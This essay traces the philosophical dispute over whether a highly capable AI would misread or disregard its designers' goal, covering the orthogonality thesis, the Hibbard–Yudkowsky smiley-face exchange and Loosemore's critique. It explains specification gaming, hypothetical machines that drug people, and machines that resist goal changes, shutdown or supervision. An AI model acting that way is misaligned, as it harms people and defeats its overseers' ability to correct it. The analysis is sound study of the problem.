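# What "intelligence" and "goal" mean in the dispute over whether a capable AI would misread its objective

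## The question, and the different senses of the two words

Since about 2001, researchers and philosophers have argued over what a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) would do if its makers stated its objective badly. One side holds that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also understand what its makers meant, and so would not carry out a grotesque version of it. The other side holds that the machine would understand what they meant but still pursue the objective they had actually built into it.

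If intelligence brings good behaviour with it, progress in AI removes one kind of accident without anyone working on it. If not, developers have a separate engineering problem, and failing to solve it does more harm the more capable the machine is. But the two sides often mean different things by "intelligence" and "goal", so it is hard to tell how far they disagree without first separating those meanings.

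### Some basic terms

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) quote the definition of superintelligence from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject: any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition concerns performance and leaves open what such an intellect would want.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final goal. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's book, describes final goals as those to which an agent tailors everything else it does. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an artificial mind whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Such a mind might also seek computers, energy and its own survival as instrumental goals, because they would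 help it count. His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent, whether dim or brilliant, could in principle have more or less any final goal. The thesis does not cover instrumental goals, which an intelligent agent will revise whenever it learns something useful.

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. Since an agent rarely knows what its actions will lead to, decision theory has it weigh each number by a probability. The expected utility of an action *a* is

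EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the action, and U(*o*) is its utility. A rational agent, on this theory, takes the action with the highest total. People often fail to decide this way, as Müller and Cannon point out, but AI researchers have long taken the scheme as their model. The function U goes in at the start, and nothing in the formula checks whether U was worth maximising.

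### Three things people mean by "intelligence"

Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a thin sense, to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", without judging the ends. This is instrumental competence, the capacity to find effective means to whatever ends a system has. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains and pleasures like anyone else, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would rather have agony next Tuesday than a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom does not need to decide whether it is, because the man may still be a superb planner, and so intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

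Bostrom chose the thin sense because he wanted to predict what powerful systems would do, and a system can be powerful without being wise. This sense also fits usage in the field. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed more than 70 definitions of intelligence into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Armstrong also uses the word this way in *General Purpose Intelligence*, which argues for a narrower version of Bostrom's thesis. But he grants in the paper's online text, *Arguing orthogonality published form*, that "intelligence" has too many connotations and that "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" would serve better.

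In ordinary life, people expect intelligence to include more than carrying out a task efficiently. An assistant who is told to "clear out the old files" and quickly shreds the tax records has not been clever. The assistant may have lacked interpretive reasonableness, the disposition to take an instruction as its author meant it. Being able to work out what the author meant does not guarantee this disposition, and a system can have the disposition with very little of the ability. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes a command on Symbolics Lisp machines called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". A programmer whose command had produced an error could type it, and the machine would guess the intended command, often correctly. DWIM had very little ability to work out intentions, but it had the disposition in full because its engineers had built it solely to do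 what the programmer meant.

A third meaning is reflective reasonableness, the disposition to judge one's own ends and revise those one finds unjustified. Müller and Cannon treat the ability to do this as part of general intelligence, the kind humans have. For example, an adult playing chess against a small child may decide that the point of the game is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win. A person raised to count grains of sand could come to ask why she bothers.

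People who hope that intelligence will keep machines safe should say which kind of reasonableness they are counting on, because the interpretive and reflective kinds can conflict. An employee may carry out every instruction as the boss meant it and never ask whether the instruction was any good. A machine that judged its own ends might understand exactly what its makers meant, find their project foolish and drop it.

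### Three things people mean by "goal"

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, gives the example of a robot whose designer wants it to carry a mug across a room in reasonable time without breaking the mug or anything else. This is the intended goal, meaning what the people giving the instruction wanted to bring about. The designer cannot give the robot this goal directly, so she writes a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness and wrong placement. The formula is the fixed specification, meaning the criterion in the system itself, regardless of what the designer had in mind. Rudner and Toner call the intended goal the ideal specification, the formula the design specification, and the robot's actual behaviour the revealed specification.

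A system can easily meet the fixed specification without achieving the intended goal. In one example, which Rudner and Toner also describe, a system steering a boat in a racing video game learned to circle endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly catching fire, because that earned more points than finishing the race. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this specification gaming and compare it to a student copying homework answers instead of learning the material. It is also commonly called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used to train or test a system without doing what the measure was meant to track.

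A system's learned goal, the outcome its behaviour in fact steers towards, can also differ from its specification. If the right place for the mug happens to be next to a lamp in every training run, the robot may learn to put mugs beside lamps, and it will place them correctly until somebody moves the lamp. Its learned goal then matches neither the designer's wish nor her formula. DeepMind (2022) calls this goal misgeneralisation, in which the system's abilities carry over to the new situation but its goal does not, so it competently pursues the wrong thing. This can happen even when the specification is correct. The learned goal is also slightly different from Rudner and Toner's revealed specification, which covers all of the observed behaviour. If a robot aims for the table but drops the mug on the way, the drop is part of its revealed specification, though its learned goal may still be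 correct.

Whether a sentence like "the machine did not pursue its goal" is true depends on which goal is meant. The burning boat pursued its goal if "goal" means earning points, but not if it means finishing the race.

### Working out an intention and acting on it

Both sides of the dispute can agree that a superintelligence would be good at working out what people mean, but they disagree about what follows from that. *The Value Learning Problem*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe, illustrates the disagreement with the example of contraception. Natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction, but people who learn this do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. They understand the process that made them but are not motivated to serve its purpose.

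Contraception shows that an agent can understand the purpose behind its own design and not be moved by it, so the claim that understanding leads to obedience needs further support. The analogy is limited, though, because natural selection has no intentions, as the paper cautions, and never tried to make humans who would follow its instructions. Engineers might try to make a machine that follows theirs, and might succeed.

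A small example helps show where that support would be needed. Suppose designers want a population's life to go well, and they code a system to maximise the average happiness people report on a daily form. The system can choose between two plans.

| Plan | Score on the reports | Score on what the designers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| A: drug everyone | 100 | 5 |
| B: better living conditions | 70 | 80 |

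System M believes that the designers wanted plan A. It has taken high marks on the forms to be the whole point, and it chooses A. System I predicts the designers' wishes correctly: it has the 5 and the 80 right. But it ranks plans by the reports, so it also chooses A. System F makes the same correct predictions as I and ranks the plans by them. It chooses B. ("Believes" means no more here than that the system holds a representation of what the designers wanted.)

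M and I act alike because they rank the two plans the same way, and they differ only in what they believe. M's error is a misreading, since it acts against the intended goal because of a false belief about what the designers intended. A false belief about the situation would also count as a misreading. I shows indifference, which means that it represents the intended goal correctly but acts against it because something else selects the action. The word implies no coldness or ill will. The boat in the harbour fits neither description because it had no representation of the designers' wishes.

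M and I look the same while the drugs go out, but correcting them is one way to tell them apart. If M was following the reports because it thought that was what the designers wanted, it switches to plan B when told that the designers would be horrified. An M that would have followed the reports regardless becomes another I. The same news has no effect on I, which already knew.

Good behaviour can be just as ambiguous. Suppose there is a probability *p* that the designers discover plan A and halt it, which leaves a score of zero. Measured by the reports, A is worth 100 × (1 − *p*), which is less than B's 70 when *p* is above 0.3. System I knows that the designers would object, so at *p* = 0.5 it chooses B, as F does. If weaker supervision lowers *p* to 0.2, A is worth 80 and I returns to the drugs. F chooses B whatever the value of *p*, because on its ranking A is never worth more than 5.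 Bostrom warns that a machine that cooperates only because cooperation serves its final goal will stop when the situation changes.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a current safety plan from Google DeepMind, makes nearly the same distinction between ignorance and indifference. It uses "misalignment" for cases where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and "mistakes" for cases where the system did not know. In its example of a mistake, a system running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it was unaware that the line needed maintenance. The paper uses "know" very broadly. The word covers a system whose training has led it to believe sincerely that the developer is wrong and the harmful act is good, which is indifference in the sense above. It also covers an "instinctive" bias, which is harder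 to classify as ignorance or indifference, since a reflex need not involve any representation of what the developer wants.

The two problems therefore have different remedies. For mistakes, Shah and colleagues list better capabilities, testing and gradual deployment among the cures. For misalignment, they propose better oversight during training, and also treating the system as an untrusted insider. This seems right for the example too, since a better model of human wishes would correct M's mistake but wouldn't fix I, which already has one.

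Which of the three systems is the most intelligent?

| System | Prediction of the designers' wishes | Coded measure | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | wrong | 100 | 5 |
| I | right | 100 | 5 |
| F | right | 70 | 80 |

I and F tie on prediction, M and I beat F on the coded measure, and F wins by a wide margin on the intended result. People who judge by different measures can still agree on every entry in the table.

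Strictly speaking, instrumental competence does not favour I over F. It measures success by a system's own ends, and both systems pick the best available plan by their own rankings. M's tie with I on the coded measure is also easily broken. If the designers have an even chance of intervening, an M that expects their approval will continue with plan A, for an expected score of 50, while I chooses B and scores 70. Knowing what people want helps with almost any plan that people can obstruct. This supports part of the optimists' claim. A very competent machine will probably not remain an M for long, but it could become either an I or an F.

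### When a dispute is about words

A verbal dispute is a disagreement that exists only because the parties use a word differently, and it ends once they settle the meanings. The philosopher Viktoria Knoll gives the example of two people who merely appear to disagree because they use "billion" differently. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, takes a famous case from William James, in which a man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing its front, its side and its back. Finding two senses of a word doesn't show that a dispute is only verbal, so the second table doesn't establish that everyone was right in their own sense. Chalmers also describes partly verbal disputes, where the parties mean different things by a sentence and also disagree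 about one or both of those things. Questions about words can matter in practice too, since a contract or a criminal charge can depend on one. In the case of the three systems, people can agree on whether to call I intelligent and still not know whether the methods that give a machine I's knowledge of human wishes also tend to give it F's way of ranking plans.

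## 2001 to 2012: the smiley-face dispute and the goal-neutral definition of intelligence

Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky had an early argument, largely by email, about whether an intelligent machine would misread its objective. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had proposed a way to make superintelligent machines love human beings. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later renamed MIRI), thought the proposal could end with a machine covering the galaxy in tiny smiling faces. Both expected the machine to be highly intelligent, but they disagreed about whether that intelligence would extend to the part that determines what counts as a happy human.

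### Hibbard's proposal and the first objections

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) argued against trying to control machines with laws. Laws like Isaac Asimov's, which forbid a robot to injure a human being, are always ambiguous, and Hibbard worried that a superintelligent machine would look for loopholes in them. He preferred to shape the machine's motives. A learning system needs something that reinforces some behaviours and discourages others, as food and pain do in animals, and Hibbard wanted human happiness to do this for machines.

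Engineers would first build "relatively simple machines" that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines learned into more complex machines, so that human happiness gave them positive reinforcement and unhappiness negative reinforcement. The complex machines would also learn to predict future human happiness and use the predictions as values.

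Hibbard knew that a badly chosen value could have horrible results. He warned that maximising average human happiness might reinforce behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where they need it.

By December 2002, Yudkowsky was arguing with Hibbard about reinforcement values on the SL4 mailing list (Yudkowsky 2002). Yudkowsky also objected to calling something millions of times smarter than a human a "machine", and Hibbard replied that this was only an argument over definitions.

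In May 2003 Hibbard also stated something close to Bostrom's later orthogonality thesis, writing that "values and intelligence are independent" (Hibbard 2003). He was answering the objection that an AI built to value human happiness could never become more intelligent than humans. More intelligence doesn't help a tic-tac-toe player who already has the best strategy, but Hibbard thought human aspirations were insatiable, so a machine could use any amount of intelligence to satisfy them. He also thought that an AI's safety depended mainly on its values, and he did not rely on intelligence to supply good ones.

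Three days later Yudkowsky raised an early form of the smiley-face objection. He wrote that a machine trained to recognize happy faces and voices could meet its standard for them with a euphoric drug, or with quintillions of tiny mannequins. The machine would seem to work until it had the power to replace people, or for as long as it calculated that it would lose a fight with them.

On 30 May 2003, Hibbard replied that a truly intelligent machine would outgrow such shortcuts. He thought the essence of intelligence was a simulation model of the world, which predicts the long-term effects of behaviour on values. A baby loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles, but as its mind develops, these simple values become connected to a much richer set of values about her. Hibbard loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but he had never concluded from his model of the world that he should replace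 her with a doll and a tape recording. He expected values to develop in the same way "in any truly intelligent AI".

This is a better argument than the one he became known for, because it describes how learning might change a system's goals. But the baby example can't show that intelligence is responsible for the change, since human infants also inherit social drives from evolution, and a machine might have none of them. People also take shortcuts to satisfy some of their simple values. For example, they put artificial sweetener in coffee and enjoy the taste even though they know it isn't sugar.

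### The emails of June 2006

Yudkowsky returned to the objection in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), a chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks. He was circulating a draft by early June of that year. He quotes Hibbard's 2001 plan as an example of technical failure, in which the machine faithfully executes the code but the code does not do what its author thinks it does.

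The chapter introduces the problem with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then sorted another 100 photographs without a mistake, but when the Pentagon tested it, it did no better than chance. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones. Yudkowsky could not find a first-hand report and warns that the story may be apocryphal, so it illustrates the problem but is not evidence for it.

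Suppose engineers train a network to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones. The training examples do not determine how it will classify a microscopic drawing of a smile. If it classifies the drawing as a smiling face, and a superintelligence has this network hard-wired as its source of value, the superintelligence may get its highest score by tiling the galaxy with such drawings. While the machine is weak, it can get high scores only by making people smile, so its makers see nothing wrong. By the time it can manufacture the drawings, it may be too powerful for them to correct.

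On 5 June Hibbard objected by email that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers would be able to build hard-wired recognition more accurate than any human's, and tiny pictures would certainly not fool it. On 7 June he asked Yudkowsky to choose between claiming that machines which learn from reinforcement would fail to be intelligent and claiming that they would be intelligent but unfriendly. The tank network had failed at intelligence, whereas the smiley-face machine was supposed to be generally intelligent but with "an absurd failure of intelligence" in the part that recognises humans and their emotions.

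In *Reply to AIRisk*, a web page that collects the exchange, Hibbard (2006) argued that Yudkowsky contradicts himself by assuming that the machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face. Richard Loosemore later made the same complaint about a wider set of scenarios.

The publication dates can obscure this order. Oxford University Press published Yudkowsky's chapter in 2008, two years after Hibbard replied to it, and the surviving draft, dated 31 August 2006, already has a footnote about his reply. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky 2011) lists Hibbard's message under 2004, but the archived email headers show June 2006. Yudkowsky's main answer, which he developed in that paper, also dates from the 2006 emails.

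### Understanding and criterion

Both men imagined a machine that chooses its actions in roughly three steps.

1. A model of the world predicts what each possible action would lead to. For the tiling plan, it predicts a galaxy of microscopic drawings, no living humans, and programmers who would have been appalled.
2. A recogniser takes each predicted outcome and returns a score for the happiness in it.
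3. A planner picks the action whose outcome has the highest score.

Hibbard treats both the model in step 1 and the recogniser in step 2 as part of the machine's understanding. In his email of 7 June, he places the failure "in the part of the system that recognizes humans and their emotions" and calls it a failure of intelligence. On this view, if the recogniser gives a drawing the same score as a happy person, the machine has mistaken the drawing for a person. A system that makes such a mistake should not be able to conquer anything, so the scenario looks contradictory.

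Yudkowsky treats the recogniser as the criterion that the machine uses its understanding to satisfy. In his email of 12 June, he agrees that a superintelligence could tell a molecular smiley from a human smile. Even an ordinary network could, since the two images are different. But the machine could still put them in the same class when it scores them, because the model in step 1 can represent every difference between a drawing and a person while the recogniser in step 2 gives them equal marks. Similarly, an exam candidate can know that the official answer key contains a mistake and still write the answer that earns the mark.

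He supported this with a small example. Trainers label three smiles positive and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars negative. The machine later encounters new smiles, along with smileys, galaxies and nanofactories. One rule counts only the human smiles as positive, and another also counts the smileys. Both rules fit every training label, and nothing in the new pictures shows which one the trainers wanted. That information has to come from the trainers' examples or from the way the machine generalises from them, and more computing power would not supply it.

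Yudkowsky pointed out that if the army had wanted a detector of cloudy days and got a detector of tanks, the programmers would have called that stupid too. The network, the photographs and the labels could all be much the same in both cases, with only the programmers' wishes being different.

Hibbard describes a misreading, like system M's with the happiness reports, and Yudkowsky describes indifference, like system I's. A machine can be excellent at step 1 and still have a terrible criterion at step 2.

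Hibbard's 2001 design fits Yudkowsky's description of it better than Hibbard's own. Relatively simple machines learn to recognise happiness, and engineers then fix the resulting recogniser in place, so it does not improve as the later machine becomes more intelligent. Hibbard could still be right that engineers would make the recogniser extremely accurate, but that is a prediction about engineering. Even a recogniser that is more accurate than humans on every face they have seen may give odd scores to objects that nobody has yet made.

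Hibbard had changed the design by then. In a 2004 paper, which he quoted in the email of 5 June, one set of processes keeps learning to recognise humans and their happiness, reinforced by the agreement of the people it currently recognises. Another set learns how to act, reinforced by the happiness that the first set recognises. In this design, the machine's intelligence can improve its recognition of humans and happiness. Yudkowsky replied that this only moved the problem, because the machine must now recognise agreement, and it might count tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as people agreeing. The design does seem circular, because the humans whose agreement counts are the ones the machine already recognises as humans, so an early mistake about who is human could be reinforced.

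Hibbard answered that people depend on agreeing about classifications all the time, and that this is how they know what others mean. There is a clear consensus that a molecular smiley face is not a human. In an email of 15 June, Hibbard argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to classify as people do "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans". The condition after "if" concerns how engineers build the machine, and intelligence alone does not satisfy it. This condition puts Hibbard's position much closer to Yudkowsky's than the charge of contradiction suggests.

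Yudkowsky proposed replacing "recognize as accurately as any human", which implies that the right answer lies in the data, with "classify in the same way humans do". Hibbard agreed that the new wording was better, but they still disagreed about whether a learning machine would come to classify things as humans do.

Hibbard fairly objected that he had never proposed the army's kind of network, and he asked Yudkowsky either to give a general proof or to criticize a stronger design. In one such design, the machine would count the dead as maximally unhappy, so it would have no reason to kill miserable people. Yudkowsky compared these refinements to rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic. His argument shows that examples and intelligence don't guarantee that a machine will learn the right criterion, but it doesn't show that every learning machine would get the criterion wrong.

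### Code that the machine runs

In an email of 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky answered a common objection to the smiley-face story, that the machine would surely know its makers had meant something else. He replied that nobody gives the AI its code to review and return if it looks wrong: "The AI *is* the code." The chapter repeats the point almost word for word. An employee can interpret a badly written instruction using aims and habits they already have, but a program has none that precede its code. Unless that code compares the program's criterion with its makers' wishes, the program won't make the comparison, even if it can describe those wishes perfectly.

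In the chapter, Yudkowsky discusses the "Do What I Mean" (DWIM) command and allows that, with enough effort and understanding, programmers might write code that cares whether they have written the wrong code. But chips do not do this automatically, and Hibbard's proposal did not include it. Programmers could also get the DWIM code itself wrong. If they defined it as maximising the programmer's satisfaction with the code, a superintelligence might alter the programmer's brain until the programmer was perfectly satisfied. Yudkowsky calls this possible but not inevitable, and concludes that DWIM is a hard technical problem.

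In his 2011 paper, he calls the mistaken picture the "ghost-in-the-machine". People who hold it imagine an agent with its own good sense that receives its code as instructions and reinterprets them if the programmer has made a mistake. He also separates two problems that the smiley-face story combines. The first is that even a million training examples may not rule out every microscopic face that a machine could engineer. The second is that even if they did, a machine that valued smiling human faces would still make as many of them as its supply of matter allowed. Its recogniser would make no mistake, but smiling faces were never what anyone wanted.

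Hibbard eventually conceded a problem of this second sort. By 2008 he wanted machines to value people's "long-term life satisfaction". In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admits that such a machine would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He credits the general problem to the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey, but still rejects the smiley-face argument and calls it moot. However, the error he describes resembles the euphoric drug example that Yudkowsky raised in 2003. Better recognition would not prevent it, because the machine already recognises satisfaction correctly and produces a great deal of it, but in a way its makers would have hated.

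### Legg and Hutter's measure

Hibbard and Yudkowsky both separated a machine's motives from its means of achieving them. Hibbard stressed this in his reply to the chapter, where he also cited Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's paper *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* as support for building AI on reinforcement. Legg and Hutter's longer paper, which the journal *Minds and Machines* received in September 2006, expressed the separation as a formula.

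In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that could compare humans, dogs, flies and robots, so it could not depend on any particular senses, surroundings or goals. They borrowed a method from animal research, where a psychologist can't tell a rat what to do and has to guide it with food. Since a machine might not understand commands either, they let rewards define the task. They acknowledge that this method mixes up solving a task with finding out what the task is.

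An agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a number, the reward. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−K(*μ*)) × V(*π*, *μ*),

where the sum runs over every environment *μ* in the set E.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *π* | the agent, described by how it acts after any given history of observations and rewards |
| *μ* | an environment, described by the observations and rewards it returns after any given history |
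| E | the set of all environments that a computer program could produce, with the total reward in each capped at 1 |
| V(*π*, *μ*) | the total reward that agent *π* can expect to collect in environment *μ* |
| K(*μ*) | the length in bits of the shortest program that produces *μ* on a chosen reference computer (its Kolmogorov complexity) |
| 2^(−K(*μ*)) | the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit |
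| Υ(*π*) | the agent's score |

An agent scores high by collecting a lot of reward in many environments, and simple environments count for more. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment, so the formula defines intelligence but is not a practical test of it.

No symbol in the formula represents what anybody intended. The rule for giving rewards is part of *μ* and is taken as given. The agent's score would be the same if the engineers who wrote that rule had wanted something quite different, unless their wishes affected the agent's observations or rewards.

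The example of the designers with the daily happiness reports illustrates this. In that example, plan A was to drug everyone and plan B was to improve living conditions. Dividing the plans' scores by 100 turns them into rewards within the cap. Suppose the reward follows the reports in one environment and the designers' wishes in another. If the shortest program is 10 bits long for the reports environment and 12 bits long for the wishes environment, the reports environment has four times the weight. These lengths are invented and much too short for any environment with people in it. The example also leaves out any reward an agent loses while finding out which environment it is in.

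| Agent's behaviour | Reward when reports pay (weight 4) | Reward when wishes pay (weight 1) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| always plan A | 1.00 | 0.05 | 4.05 |
| always plan B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 3.60 |
| A when reports pay, B when wishes pay | 1.00 | 0.80 | 4.80 |

The agent with the highest total must be able to work out what the designers want, since otherwise it would lose reward in the wishes environment. It does what they want only where that earns reward, and the agent that always does what they want has the lowest total.

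The formula gives optimists only weak support for the claim that high intelligence includes an understanding of people, and none for the claim that it includes a disposition to do what they want. E includes environments in which people give vague orders and reward whoever does what they meant, and an agent that can't infer intentions will do badly in them. But an environment with a realistic person in it would need a very long program, so its weight would be tiny, and an agent could probably fail in all such environments and lose almost nothing from its score.

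The measure is also less neutral about goals than it appears. It allows any reward rule, but an agent must pursue the reward to score well. A machine whose goal was to count the sand on Boracay would score low in environments that rewarded something else, however ingeniously it counted. It would score high only if an engineer made counting earn the reward. Five years later, Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean instrumental competence, for which the sand-counter would get full credit.

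### Bostrom's definition and the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom argued in 2012 that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. He pictured the orthogonality thesis as a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents a logically possible agent. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, so an agent's position on one axis does not indicate its position on the other.

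He included the words "more or less" in the thesis to allow for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, because the goal would need more memory than the system has. An intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom borrowed an example from Yudkowsky's chapter to show how easily people misjudge motives. Old science-fiction magazine covers showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist seems to have treated her attractiveness as a property of the woman that even an insect would notice, without asking what an insect would find attractive. Yudkowsky had accused Hibbard of a similar mistake in 2006, arguing that a picture does not come labeled as a good example of happiness.

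Bostrom compares his thesis with David Hume's view that beliefs never motivate anyone without some desire. This view conflicts with the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is good and be moved to act by it. If Hume was right, a machine that correctly believed its makers wanted happy people would not act on that belief unless it also wanted what they wanted.

Bostrom gives three ways the thesis could hold even if Hume is wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves. A strong enough standing desire might override those beliefs, a very intelligent machine might never acquire them, or engineers might build a system so alien that it has nothing much like beliefs and desires at all. On the second possibility, a machine that was superb at predicting human behaviour would have to learn what people believe about right and wrong, but it could do so without sharing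 their beliefs, as a historian of religion can explain a doctrine without holding it.

Bostrom also gives a reason to expect bad goals to last. A machine is more likely to achieve its present final goal if it still has that goal in the future, so it has an instrumental reason to stop anyone, including itself, from changing that goal. He notes that a machine might still change its goals so that others would trust it in a bargain, or because one of its goals was to become compassionate. Without such a reason, a machine that discovered its makers regretted its goal would keep the goal and become more careful around them.

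### Whether the definition decides the matter

Bostrom defines intelligence without any judgement about ends, and he then argues that intelligence does not determine ends. Someone who thinks that intelligence includes taking instructions as people meant them could object that Bostrom has made his thesis true by definition. Müller and Cannon later argued that the case for AI risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses.

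The reply is that the definition of "intelligence" does not determine which machines are possible. If everyone reserved "intelligent" for systems with interpretive reasonableness, the machine that tiles the galaxy would be unintelligent by definition. But if anyone could build it, it would still be very good at predicting and planning, and people would be no safer from it. Armstrong is willing to say "efficiency" instead of "intelligence", which shows that the thesis does not depend on the disputed word.

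This reply also limits what Bostrom's side can claim. His definition shows only that a brilliant sand-counter can be described without contradiction, not that the laws of nature or any practical way of building minds would allow one. For that he needs the further claim that planning ability can be attached to any goal, which could turn out to be false. The mind that longs to be stupid is a minor exception to that claim. Bostrom found it by thinking about how such a mind would behave over time, which he could not have learned from a definition.

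The thesis is also only about what is possible, not what is likely. In a footnote, Bostrom says it does not imply that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings. Elsewhere in the paper, he separately claims that a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build in than human-like values.

How likely a machine is to have a particular goal depends on how people build it. Bostrom notes that if they copied a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer, the copy might inherit the original's motives, though these could be corrupted in the process. A program written from scratch would not inherit motives this way. The orthogonality thesis applies equally to both, but they would likely have different goals.

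Yudkowsky kept the two questions apart when he retold the smiley-face story in Edge's essay collection *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He asked why it should be hard to give a powerful mind a good goal if it could have any goal, and answered that programmers get what they programmed, which may not be what they wanted. This is a claim about how engineering tends to go, and evidence about real learning systems could support or undermine it.

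Hibbard's best argument was also about likelihood. He did not think anyone could prove that a machine would stay friendly forever, and wrote in June 2006 that "more likely" was about the best anyone could do. If he was right that a machine's simple values grow richer as it learns about people, a brilliant sand-counting machine would still be possible, but engineers who trained their machines among people would be unlikely to produce one by accident.

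## 2012 to 2015: Loosemore's charge of incoherence and Bensinger's reply

In a 2012 book chapter, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm of MIRI imagined the Golem Genie, a superintelligence with enormous power that follows instructions exactly. If someone told it to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with trillions of digital minds, each replaying a single pleasant experience. Muehlhauser and Helm blamed its superpower, which lets it reach its goals by methods nobody expected, and its literalness, which means that it recognises only precise specifications of rules and values. People leave most of what they want unsaid when they give an instruction, and the genie would not fill in what is missing.

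Similar stories were circulating about happiness. Muehlhauser warned in his list of questions and answers for MIRI that a superintelligence with the goal of maximising human happiness might rewire people to enjoy sitting in jars, because that could be easier than building a utopia. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* in 2012 that an all-powerful computer with a similar goal might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to rewards.

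Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College, thought that these stories contradicted themselves. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he asks how a machine could be intelligent enough to be unstoppable and still believe that benevolence might involve violently forcing people to do something against their will. If a person proposed the drip, others would doubt her sanity.

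Rob Bensinger, who later worked for MIRI, answered an earlier version of Loosemore's complaint in a 2013 essay, before the paper came out. In 2015 Loosemore posted a longer version of the paper on the discussion site LessWrong, where he argued with his critics in a long comment thread.

### Loosemore's argument

Hibbard had accused Yudkowsky of imagining a machine that could control the galaxy but couldn't tell a smiley face from a human face. Loosemore quotes the accusation with approval, but his own four-step argument would work even if the machine could tell them apart.

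1. A superintelligence knows that its own reasoning is fallible.
2. When it announces its plan to drug everyone, its makers protest. Their protest is strong evidence that the reasoning behind the plan has gone wrong.
3. If the machine goes ahead anyway, it treats its conclusion as beyond doubt, which contradicts what it knows about itself.
4. A machine that tolerated such contradictions would have made similar mistakes throughout its development, so it would never have become powerful enough to threaten anyone.

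For the first step, Loosemore lists several things that any such machine would know. Its more abstract concepts have no clear boundaries, and new information can overturn what it now believes. Its probabilities contain errors. Updates to its reasoning methods may have unexpected effects. It also has limited time, so it must cut some searches short, and its conclusion may depend on where it stopped.

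Loosemore's 2015 version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, gives more detail on the other steps. In the comments, he describes the evidence the machine would receive. People would scream, which is a sign of extreme unhappiness, beg the machine to stop, and patiently explain that happiness depends on everything people desire and not only on dopamine. He also asks why the machine would ignore such evidence only this once. He thinks it more likely would have done so for its "entire childhood".

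Loosemore calls the assumption he finds in these stories the doctrine of logical infallibility. A machine that follows the doctrine may attach a probability to each of its conclusions, but once it has reached a conclusion, it can't consider that its own reasoning might have been wrong, whatever the evidence. Loosemore reads the Golem Genie's literalness as a clear statement of this doctrine. He also finds it in the work of Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that goal-driven AI systems would resist being switched off and would gather resources unless their designers took special precautions. Loosemore later reported that Omohundro had agreed with him about this in conversation. The passages he quotes from Muehlhauser and Helm never mention infallibility, and he infers the doctrine from what their machine does.

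### Logical AI and swarm relaxation

According to Loosemore, the stories seem plausible only because they are based on an assumed design, which he calls canonical logical AI. In this design, each unit of knowledge stands for something identifiable in the world. Logical rules combine the units into statements, each with some degree of truth. The machine's goals are statements of the same kind, which a planner breaks down into subgoals. The machine also has a utility function and tries to maximise expected utility.

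Loosemore prefers a design he calls swarm relaxation. It has a very large number of simple units, many of which don't represent anything in particular. The units keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many as possible of the weak constraints between them. People may read a word with a smudged letter in a similar way, since the other letters, the sentence and the topic all push them towards the same answer. Loosemore wants motivation to work this way too, so that no single faulty goal statement could ruin the machine's behaviour.

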